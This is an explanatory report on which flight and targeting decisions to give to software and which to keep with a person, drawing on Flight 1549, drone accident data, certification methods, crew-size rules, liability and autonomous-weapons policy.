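On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and flew into a flock of Canada geese at less than 3,000 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

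Sullenberger took the controls about 12 seconds after the geese hit and called for the double engine failure checklist five seconds later. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have plenty of time. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover, and the pilots never reached the instructions for landing on water.

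Sullenberger immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, although the crew never got far enough in the checklist to reach that step. The NTSB found that starting it early kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which includes protection against a stall. Software that followed the checklist line by line would have lost that protection. But a designer who had thought about low-altitude failures could have programmed the software to take the same step within a second.

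The NTSB also investigated whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who knew in advance what would happen flew the emergency in an engineering simulator and turned towards an airport at once.

| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

The investigators then ran one test, to runway 13, that allowed 35 seconds for the crew to understand the damage and decide what to do. The aircraft did not reach the runway. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back to LaGuardia, but they showed this only for a pilot who turned immediately. Airbus agreed that a return was technically feasible but still considered landing on the river the right choice.

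Current software could do parts of this job better than the crew. A planning program can calculate a gliding path to a runway in under a second, and in one reconstruction LaGuardia was within reach if the approach began within about 16 seconds. Software could also have held the speed more accurately. Sullenberger believed he was keeping a safe margin, but in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed. The NTSB linked this to the hard impact and the damage to the fuselage. Software was already helping at that point by limiting how far he could raise the nose, to prevent a stall.

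It is harder to say whether software would have chosen well. The left engine was still turning and appeared to be working at reduced power, so a rule for the failure of both engines might not have applied. A program limited to runways could not have chosen the river.

Turning back was risky even with a quick diagnosis. If a turn towards runway 13 succeeds five times in seven and everyone on board dies when it fails, the expected number of deaths is 2/7 × 155, or about 44, plus anyone killed in Manhattan. Seven attempts are too few for a good estimate, since they are consistent with a true success rate from about 29 to 96 per cent. Ditching is the better choice if its expected number of deaths is lower, but nobody had a reliable figure for that. The choice would have been much easier for a cargo plane with nobody on board, because the river endangered fewer people on the ground.

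The aircraft's slide-rafts, as well as its crew, contributed to the good outcome. The NTSB (2010) pointed out that many of the 64 people who sheltered in the forward slide-rafts would probably have ended up in the water without them. The flight is still strong evidence that people can improvise when their instructions do not fit the situation. Like Air France 447, though, it is a single case and cannot show how often people succeed or fail.

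### Military drones and crewed aircraft

Military drones have flown long enough to provide accident rates. The US Air Force counts Class A mishaps, which kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cost more than a set amount, now $2.5 million. Its larger drones had 13 of these mishaps in fiscal year 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force analyst said this rate was lower than the F-16's.

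More recent figures are incomplete. The Reaper averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year from 2015 to 2021, and the Air Force has not updated its public Reaper data since then. By 5 August 2025, it had recorded three Class A mishaps for all its drones that year. This is weak evidence of improvement, because at the Reaper's old average, chance alone would produce a count that low at least one time in seven.

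The combined accident rate for crewed and pilotless aircraft also varies considerably from year to year. The US military's rate of severe accidents was 55 per cent higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier, according to Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The Air Force then had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and its preliminary rate for 2026 was lower still, with 11 mishaps by late May, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports. Comparing drones in one year with crewed aircraft in another could therefore make either look safer.

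Even figures from the same year are hard to compare, because accident rates per flight hour favour aircraft that make long flights. If every landing has a 1 in 25,000 chance of an accident, a drone that flies for 20 hours at a time makes 5,000 landings in 100,000 hours and has 0.2 landing accidents on average. A fighter that flies for two hours at a time makes 50,000 landings and has two accidents, which is ten times the drone's rate even though each landing is equally safe.

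Fighters also train for combat at low height and in tight turns, so a surveillance aircraft would be a fairer comparison for a Reaper. Other differences make the drones look less safe. Experts told Task & Purpose that commanders send Reapers where they would not risk a crew. An air force may also accept cheaper parts and fewer backup systems in an aircraft that carries nobody. Analysts also have to check whether a total of destroyed aircraft includes losses to enemy fire, which have nothing to do with who is flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed in the war in Iran in the first months of 2026.

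The biggest problem with judging software by the accident rates of Predators and Reapers is that people on the ground still fly or direct these drones. The rates are evidence about moving a pilot out of the aircraft, but only weak evidence about giving the pilot's decisions to software.

### Automatic and manual landings

Landings offer a more direct test because software and people can land the same type of drone. Air Force crews landed Reapers by hand for years, through a camera and a delayed radio link, before the service introduced automatic landing. Software on board avoids the delay and does not need to judge height from a flat picture, so it can probably land more safely. The break in the public data after 2021 makes this hard to check.

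Automatic landing can cause accidents of its own. Three of the five British Watchkeeper drones lost by 2018 crashed during an automatic landing or just after one. These losses alone don't show whether automatic landing is safer than manual landing. That comparison would require the number of landings and the record of a similar drone that people landed by hand in the same weather.

The weather matters because operators do not assign landings at random. They may let software land on calm days and have an experienced pilot take over when the wind is strong. The invented figures in the table show how misleading the totals can then be.

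| | Automatic landings | Accidents | Manual landings | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm weather | 9,000 | 9 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Rough weather | 1,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 19 | 10,000 | 41 |

In these figures the pilots' accident rate is half the software's in both calm weather (1 in 2,000 compared with 1 in 1,000) and rough weather (1 in 200 compared with 1 in 100). The totals still make automatic landing look more than twice as safe, because the pilots handled most of the rough-weather landings. Totals can also make automatic landing look worse than it is if an operator relies on it in fog, as Watchkeeper's crew did at Boscombe Down. A fair comparison needs the weather, the runway and the condition of the aircraft for every landing, including those without accidents.

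### Thirty million flights

If past accidents cannot show that software is safer, an operator could try to prove it by flying aircraft without pilots. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at about 1 in 5 million, so 1 in 10 million is a reasonable target for software claimed to be safer.

By the 3/n formula, it takes about 30 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fatal accident rate is below 1 in 10 million flights. At 6,000 flights a day, roughly the number Amazon's drones make, this would take nearly 14 years. If a fatal accident happened in that time, the rate could still be shown to be that low, but it would take much longer.

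| Fatal accidents so far | Flights required | Time at 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 14 years |
| 1 | 47 million | 22 years |
| 2 | 63 million | 29 years |

A system that is safe enough can also fail the test. If its true rate is one fatal accident in 20 million flights, half the target rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million flights without one. Even at one in 100 million, about a quarter of such trials would include a fatal accident.

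The count of flights may restart whenever engineers make a major change to the software. With a new version every six months, each version would complete about 1.1 million flights. If none of those flights ended in a death, the operator could claim a rate of fatal flights below about 1 in 365,000. Engineers can reasonably carry over some of the earlier experience if a change affects only one function, though the Pendleton update shows the risk of doing so.

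The amount of traffic greatly affects how much a safety record can show. At the average rate of 2007 to 2016, the world's jets would complete 30 million flights in about 15 months, while Joby's 400 or so flights would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 130. Even so, a safety improvement in a system as safe as the airlines can take up to six years to show in the accident statistics, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and by then so much else has changed that it is difficult to credit any one measure.

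A parcel drone may not need to meet the same safety standard as an airliner, because it carries nobody and will usually kill no one when it crashes. A regulator could reasonably accept far more lost drones than lost airliners and set a separate limit on the risk to people on the ground. But a company cannot use a drone's record of harmless crashes to argue that the same software is ready for passengers.

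### What certification adds

Flight experience has never been enough to prove even a piloted airliner safe. Regulators generally expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

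Manufacturers therefore divide the problem into parts that they can test. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. They can support this figure with 300,000 hours of running time, spread over many units, without a failure. If either of two computers can fly the aircraft, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours. The result depends partly on the engineers' judgement of how independent the computers are.

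Software does not wear out, so engineers do not usually give it a failure rate. Instead, they have to show that they developed it carefully enough for the harm it could do. For the most critical software, they trace every line to a requirement and test that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. This method is good at finding bugs but much less effective against faults in the specification. It also doesn't suit learned components, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements.

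Simulation lets developers concentrate on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. If one flight in 10,000 includes a close encounter with another aircraft, 30 million flights contain about 3,000 encounters. A developer can simulate that many overnight. This tests the software against this one danger as much as 30 million real flights would, provided that the simulated aircraft behave like real ones and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct.

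In safety analyses of crewed aircraft, manufacturers often assume that a pilot will deal with a failure, as Boeing did when it allowed three seconds for a response. Without a pilot, the manufacturer has to provide software or another backup to do what the pilot was assumed to do, and show that it works. A failure that is a nuisance with a crew on board may destroy an aircraft without one. It would therefore be a serious mistake to reuse an existing safety analysis with only the pilot removed.

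Flight 1549 also shows how tests can miss real conditions. The most demanding bird test, which uses a single large bird of a flocking species, did not apply to the A320's engines because their inlets were too small. That test also did not send the bird into the engine's core, where the geese did the decisive damage. For smaller birds, the rules required the fan to turn at full speed during the test, because birds hit the blades hardest at that speed. The accident engines were turning at about 80 per cent, and the NTSB found that a slower fan lets more of a bird through to the core.

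The water-landing analysis was optimistic in a different way, because it assumed that the aircraft would meet the water at an angle of only half a degree. In 12 usable simulator runs, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique, achieved an angle that shallow. The others came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and Sullenberger came down at 3.4. Software might fly the shallow approach more consistently, but someone would first have to discover that pilots could not fly it reliably.

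Regulators need real flights to reveal wrong assumptions like these. Those flights are safest over empty land or sea, but an aircraft that has flown only over a desert has encountered few geese, construction cranes or cables.

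## Which decisions to delegate and which to keep with a person

A pilotless flight contains many decisions, and they need not all go to the same party. On one cargo flight, software could hold the altitude, a supervisor could choose where to divert, and an engineer could have settled the lost-link route a month earlier. Six questions help to allocate each decision:

- Is there time for a person to decide?
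- Can someone specify the right answer in advance?
- Are the software's inputs reliable?
- Can anyone reverse the decision?
- Would a person do better?
- Must someone answer for the choice?

### Applying the six tests

The time available depends on staffing as well as on the aircraft. A supervisor who responds in 10.5 seconds, as in the earlier example, can handle a decision that allows a minute. With twelve aircraft, the same supervisor takes a minute and a half on average to become free, so the response takes about 100 seconds, which is too long.

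Designers could test whether they can specify a decision by describing 50 past situations to several experienced pilots separately. If the pilots agree and a proposed rule gives the same answers, software can probably apply it. Holding an altitude of 9,000 feet passes this test easily, but choosing between a road and a school playing field does not, because the answer changes with the hour, the school holidays and the traffic. Even a rule that fits all 50 cases could fail in up to 6 per cent of new ones, by the 3/n formula.

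To get reliable inputs, the software needs sources that fail for different reasons, as it does for landing detection. When inputs are bad, handing the decision to a person helps only if that person has better information. A remote supervisor often sees only what the aircraft's sensors report, so a height error that misleads the software may mislead the supervisor too.

Reversibility depends partly on how long a mistake stays correctable. A wrong turn at cruising height wastes some fuel, and a supervisor who notices it five minutes later can still correct it. A delivery drone that stops its motors in the air is lost within seconds, so all the checking has to happen before the command to stop them.

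Designers should compare the software with the supervisor who will actually be on duty, perhaps at 4 a.m. with three other aircraft to watch. Software is clearly better at keeping the speed within a few knots of its target. People have the better record in situations that nobody anticipated, although Air France 447 shows that they can fail badly there too. For many decisions between these extremes, nobody has measured the error rates of both software and people.

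Some choices endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as those who live near a crash site. They have a claim to know who made the choice and why, even if software would choose better than any person. The person who answers for the choice does not have to be watching when it is made. For example, an operations manager who approves a list of crash sites in March can answer for a crash in June.

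### When the tests conflict

Whether to keep a decision with a person depends first on how much time it allows, because a person who has too little time to respond cannot use their final say. If a person must be accountable for a decision that allows only three seconds, the software can act on a rule that a named person approved before the flight. The operator can also give supervisors more time to decide by flying higher or assigning each of them fewer aircraft. If a decision cannot wait for a person and nobody can specify it well enough for software, the aircraft should avoid places where that decision could arise.

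When there is time but the situation is hard to specify, software can prepare the options and leave the choice to a person. If neither the software nor the person has reliable information, the best action is usually the easiest one to reverse, such as climbing away from a doubtful landing.

A harder conflict arises when the software is nearly always right, but the decision seems too important to leave to it. Requiring a supervisor's approval improves safety only if

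errors stopped × harm of an error > good choices blocked × harm of a block + harm from waiting

Suppose the software makes 100,000 choices, 100 of them wrong, and a supervisor must approve each one. If the supervisor stops half of the wrong choices but also blocks 1 per cent of the right ones, approval prevents 50 errors and blocks 999 good choices. Ignoring the delay, requiring approval is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 20 times as much harm as blocking a good choice.

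A weather diversion probably meets this condition, because blocking a good diversion usually leaves time to reconsider, while a bad one can lead to a crash. Collision avoidance does not meet it, because blocking the right manoeuvre can cause the collision.

As software improves, it becomes harder to justify having a supervisor approve each choice. If the software gets only one choice in 100,000 wrong, the supervisor blocks about 2,000 good choices for each error stopped. The supervisor may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people who almost never see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. The main remaining reason to require approval is that someone must answer for the choice, and having a person approve the rule in advance may be a better way to ensure that someone does.

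### A cargo flight, decision by decision

The table shows how the tests apply to a single-engine freighter with nobody on board, assuming that one supervisor watches a few aircraft and that the freighter can land itself.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may override | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a software update | A named engineer | The operator's safety manager or the regulator | Keep the old version, or ground the fleet if it is unsafe |
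| Starting the flight | The supervisor | Software, if a check fails; air traffic control | Stay on the ground |
| Rejecting the take-off | Software | The supervisor may order a stop while enough runway remains, but may not cancel one | Take off and return to land |
| Holding altitude | Software | The supervisor | A backup computer |
| Ignoring a faulty sensor | Software, by comparing sources | The supervisor | Use the remaining sources and land early |
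| Avoiding a collision | Software | The supervisor, with a separate command | Controllers move other traffic away |
| Diverting for weather | The supervisor, from options the software ranks | Software may refuse an airport beyond the aircraft's range | After two minutes without an answer, take the top option |
| Acting on lost link | Software, using a procedure that controllers already have | Nobody, until the link returns | Land at the airport in the procedure |
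| Stopping the engine in flight | The supervisor | The operator's duty engineer may object if there is time | Leave the engine running |
| Choosing a crash site | Software, from a list the operator approved | The supervisor, if there is time | Open ground on the stored map |
| Abandoning a landing | Software or the supervisor, whichever acts first | Neither may cancel it | Try again or divert |

Software should decide whether to reject a take-off because even a short delay uses a lot of runway. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 40 metres a second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If it brakes at once, it stops in 267 metres. If it keeps accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds while someone decides, it needs 482 metres. A supervisor who cancelled a stop halfway through could leave the aircraft with too little runway to take off or stop.

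Stopping the only engine is more debatable. Except near the ground, a supervisor usually has time to check a fire warning, and acting on a false one would leave a working aircraft without power. But a real fire could destroy the aircraft during the check. An operator might reasonably let software stop the engine if two different kinds of sensor both detected a fire and a runway was within gliding range.

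The crash-site row divides one decision among three parties because the tests conflict. The operator has weeks to visit possible sites and rank them, with one ranking for school hours and another for the night. The software can calculate in a fraction of a second which sites the aircraft can reach. The supervisor may have information that the operator and software lack, such as that a fair has opened on the chosen field. A failure just after take-off leaves the supervisor no time to act, so the operator's ranking matters most then.

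### Two pilots, one pilot or none

Pilot unions want two pilots on duty throughout an airliner's flight. Airbus and other manufacturers have proposed leaving one on duty during the cruise. Joby and Reliable Robotics want to move the pilot to the ground, starting with smaller aircraft.

The unions' case is strongest when a pilot becomes ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion to the one-pilot cruise study, cites US figures for 1980 to 1989. In scheduled airline service, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all with a single pilot. These figures probably overstate the contrast because they come from accident data, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered and landed.

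The medical standard for airline pilots also relies on a colleague. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may have up to a 1 per cent chance of incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million in any hour. In the usual derivation, take-off and landing make up a tenth of the flight, and the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one in 100 cases that occur then:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour

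Without a second pilot, or software that can take over, the aircraft could crash every time the pilot was incapacitated. The risk of a crash would then be one in a million per hour, a thousand times higher.

One-pilot cruise avoids much of this objection. Two pilots would still handle take-off and landing, and during the cruise an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while the other pilot returns. Supporters can also point out that some small jets already need only one pilot for the whole flight, and Rutten and colleagues list the Cessna Citation 525, Pilatus PC-24 and Honda HA-420 as examples. They say regulators require two pilots in large aircraft partly because a crash would kill many more people. The higher death toll is a good reason for extra protection, but it does not show that one person cannot manage a quiet cruise.

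The companies that want nobody on board can choose an easier comparison, because a small freighter such as the Caravan often has only one pilot. A remote supervisor would replace one person who may be tired, rather than a crew of two, and a crash would kill nobody on board. An aircraft that can land itself after losing its link can also land itself if its supervisor collapses, and a rested colleague can take over from a tired supervisor during the flight.

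The three sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often pilots become unfit to fly. Rutten and colleagues quote a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. This looks too low, since US airlines flew very roughly 90 million hours in the 1980s, and 51 cases would be about 6 per 10 million. In a survey for the same project, crew members noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, or once in 167 three-hour flights. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, but subtle incapacitation seems to be thousands of times more common than collapse. Unions can argue that a second pilot was useful on thousands of occasions, while manufacturers can argue that nearly all those flights would have landed safely anyway.

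Doubts about one-pilot cruise extend beyond the unions, and how soon a sleeping pilot becomes useful is also disputed. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records a discussion between the European researchers and aviation organisations. Rui Pombal of the airline association IATA warned that sleep inertia could still affect a pilot woken for an emergency. Dorothee Fischer, one of the researchers, said that none of the laboratory studies in their review had used pilots. Ney Ricardo Moscati of the manufacturer Embraer asked whether pilots could sleep on command.

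Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, asked which pilot would be alone in the cockpit. The proposal would not change licensing rules, so it could be a first officer with the minimum experience. Larger trials could settle some of these questions, and airlines could also record how often a second pilot corrects the first.

For aircraft with nobody on board, the main unknowns are how often the link to the ground and the software fail together, and how often a pilot on board would have prevented the resulting crash. Better figures would narrow the dispute, but passengers, freight companies and people under the flight path could still disagree about how much extra risk a cheaper flight justifies.

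### Where the rules draw the line

European rules still require two pilots in large airliners. Rutten and colleagues explain that EASA would have to change its crew rule, ORO.FC.200, to allow one pilot for the whole flight. The manufacturer would also have to show that one person could navigate, communicate, avoid collisions, monitor the systems and make command decisions in every phase. EASA can draw on the 2025 study in its rulemaking task on smaller crews, RMT.0739, and the study gives EASA little reason to hurry.

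EASA limited publicity for the research because the subject was so sensitive. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) states that the agency asked the project in 2023 to stop promoting its website, and that the researchers did not present at conferences. They focused instead on meeting with unions, airlines and manufacturers. These groups know the subject well, but outside researchers had fewer chances to challenge the methods during the experiments.

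EASA also sorts artificial intelligence into three levels. At level 1, the system assists a person. At level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the person can take over. At level 3, the system acts largely by itself, either with a person who can override it (3A) or without one (3B). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on making such systems trustworthy, including how to manage training data, explain outputs and design the work of the people involved. The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2, so it offers no route to approval for a machine-learning component that chooses a crash site by itself.

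EASA's levels could misrepresent how much authority an aircraft's software has, because its guidance has so far concentrated on machine learning. A hand-written rule can also act before anyone can stop it. The drone rule "if landed, cut the motors" leaves people with less control than a learned component that recommends a runway, but only the learned component would come under the additional AI guidance.

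Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires designers of high-risk AI systems to let people understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. The Act's 2024 text does not apply Article 14 directly to products under EU aviation law. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

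The US plans separate rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. They were still pending on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final text had been under White House review since 10 July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a Department of Transportation official saying at an industry event that the published proposal was "very much what's coming".

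The proposal covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). It would include Amazon's MK30 but not a Cessna Caravan. The proposal would give the main responsibility for safe operation to the company instead of an individual pilot. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for all its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor the drones and can intervene. Manufacturers would have to declare that each design meets accepted standards.

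It makes sense to hold the company responsible for drones that nobody steers by hand, because the company chooses the routes, the number of drones and the staff. The proposed right-of-way rule, which would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, is harder to defend. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for busy controlled airspace, take-offs and landings at airports and heliports, and the most densely populated areas.

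Pilots can give way only to drones they can see. A pilot who spots one 500 metres away, closing at 80 metres a second, has about six seconds to avoid it. FAA guidance on avoiding collisions allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see, recognise and avoid another aircraft. The rule would therefore give pilots a legal duty without enough information or time to carry it out. A radio that broadcasts the aircraft's position would solve much of this problem, but only for pilots who fit one. The FAA reopened public comment on the issue in January 2026, so the final rule may differ.

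### Who is responsible when software decides

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control and foresee what it does. A learning machine follows patterns that its makers did not write and its operator cannot predict. He concluded that such a machine will take some actions for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

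Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon chooses a target by itself, and the attack would be a war crime if a person had carried it out. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that war is just only if someone can answer for each death, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

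The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after its release and weaker for aircraft, whose learned components normally do not change in flight. A company that accepts one false landing in 10,000 flights can foresee that some flights will fail, even if it cannot foresee which ones. It is therefore responsible for accepting that rate, just as an airline is responsible for how long it uses a part that wears out. The gap in responsibility is more serious when the component fails in conditions that careful testers had no reason to consider.

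In 2019, the anthropologist M. C. Elish described a different danger, the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 was one of her examples. The pilots made real mistakes, but people who focus on them can overlook the misleading stall warning and the lack of training.

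When an automated system fails, blame sometimes falls on an individual rather than the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and so bore some of the blame, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. After the 737 MAX crashes, however, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge, and a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors had charged. A company can therefore be held responsible when investigators obtain its records and prosecutors pursue it.

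Some philosophers reply that people can close the responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will answer for what the system does. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that responsibility depends on arrangements people make, which the technology does not determine. That year, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon beforehand, as a condition of the post. Sparrow could object that accepting blame for something one cannot control does not make the blame deserved. The reply is stronger if the person who accepts responsibility can also refuse to deploy the system.

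The law can compensate injured people without settling this argument. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that a particular engineer was careless. Punishment, unlike compensation, should require personal fault.

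Rules can also assign responsibility for software that AI tools help to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US defence instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The table treats software updates the same way, but the reviewer needs enough time to check the code. If a tool produces 20,000 lines and a careful reviewer can check 400 an hour, the review takes 50 hours. A manager who allows one day makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for faults they had no time to find.

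A fair rule is that responsibility should fall on whoever had the power to change the outcome. A supervisor who has time, a clear warning and a working command but ignores the warning deserves much of the blame. If any of the five conditions for a real safeguard was missing, investigators should look first at whoever designed or staffed the system. For a crash during a lost link, that usually means the company that approved the procedure.

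### Decisions to use force

A decision to kill is irreversible and hard to specify, and somebody must answer for it. These are strong reasons to keep it with a person, but some attacks leave almost no time to decide. A ship that detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, has 20 seconds before impact. If it must launch its own missile at least eight seconds before impact, the decision can take no more than 12 seconds. A person who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve one, but not a second at another missile arriving at the same time.

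Automatic defence against missiles is relatively easy to justify because missiles have an unusual speed and path, and a commander can switch the system on for a limited time and area. The system still needs a way to avoid shooting at friendly or civilian aircraft.

Human control does not guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, acting under stress, shot down Iran Air flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the Airbus was descending towards them, although the ship's own computer data correctly showed it climbing.

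Attacks on the ground are harder to specify. Suppose a drone scans 10 missile launchers and 990 civilian vehicles, and its software classifies each kind correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will identify about 10 launchers correctly and mistake about 10 civilian vehicles for launchers, so about half of its proposed targets will be wrong. In a desert with 10 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles, the same software would mistake a civilian vehicle for a launcher only about once in ten missions. A commander therefore cannot judge from an accuracy figure alone whether the weapon is safe to use in a particular place.

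A person who examines the 20 proposed targets and rejects nine in ten of the false ones leaves about one false target. If all 20 arrive within two minutes, the person has six seconds for each, and approval may become a formality.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised defences against sudden attacks.

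The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean approving a target, or deciding beforehand where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. This flexibility lets the same policy cover missile defence and a drone over a city, but it leaves the most important choice to the officials who apply it. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

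The directive's wording may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the memorandum's passage on commanders' accountability refers only to obligations concerning free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not specify who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

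US targeting doctrine is also moving towards less direct control. A revision approved in April describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. In this report's terms, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These accounts can both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

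Monitoring works only if someone does it. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 out of more than 300 is a small sample. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

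Organisational changes could make this gap more important. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must pass legislation to create it in full. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable pilotless systems quickly. Unless staffing grows too, each supervisor will have less time per aircraft.

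The best argument for giving software a larger role comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot first, whereas commanders can accept the loss of a drone, so its software could wait until a threat is certain. This is a good reason to let software block a strike, for example when a protected hospital is within the blast radius or the target no longer matches the one a commander approved. Blocking a strike by mistake can also get people killed, for instance if troops under fire need help, so a commander may need the power to override the software and should answer for doing so.

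Letting software begin an attack on people is much harder to justify. A person may be surrendering, wounded or carrying a tool that resembles a rifle, and designers cannot list every sign that distinguishes these cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, duration, area and situations of use. That division fits the tests fairly well. If no person can examine a human target in time, the aircraft should hold fire by default.
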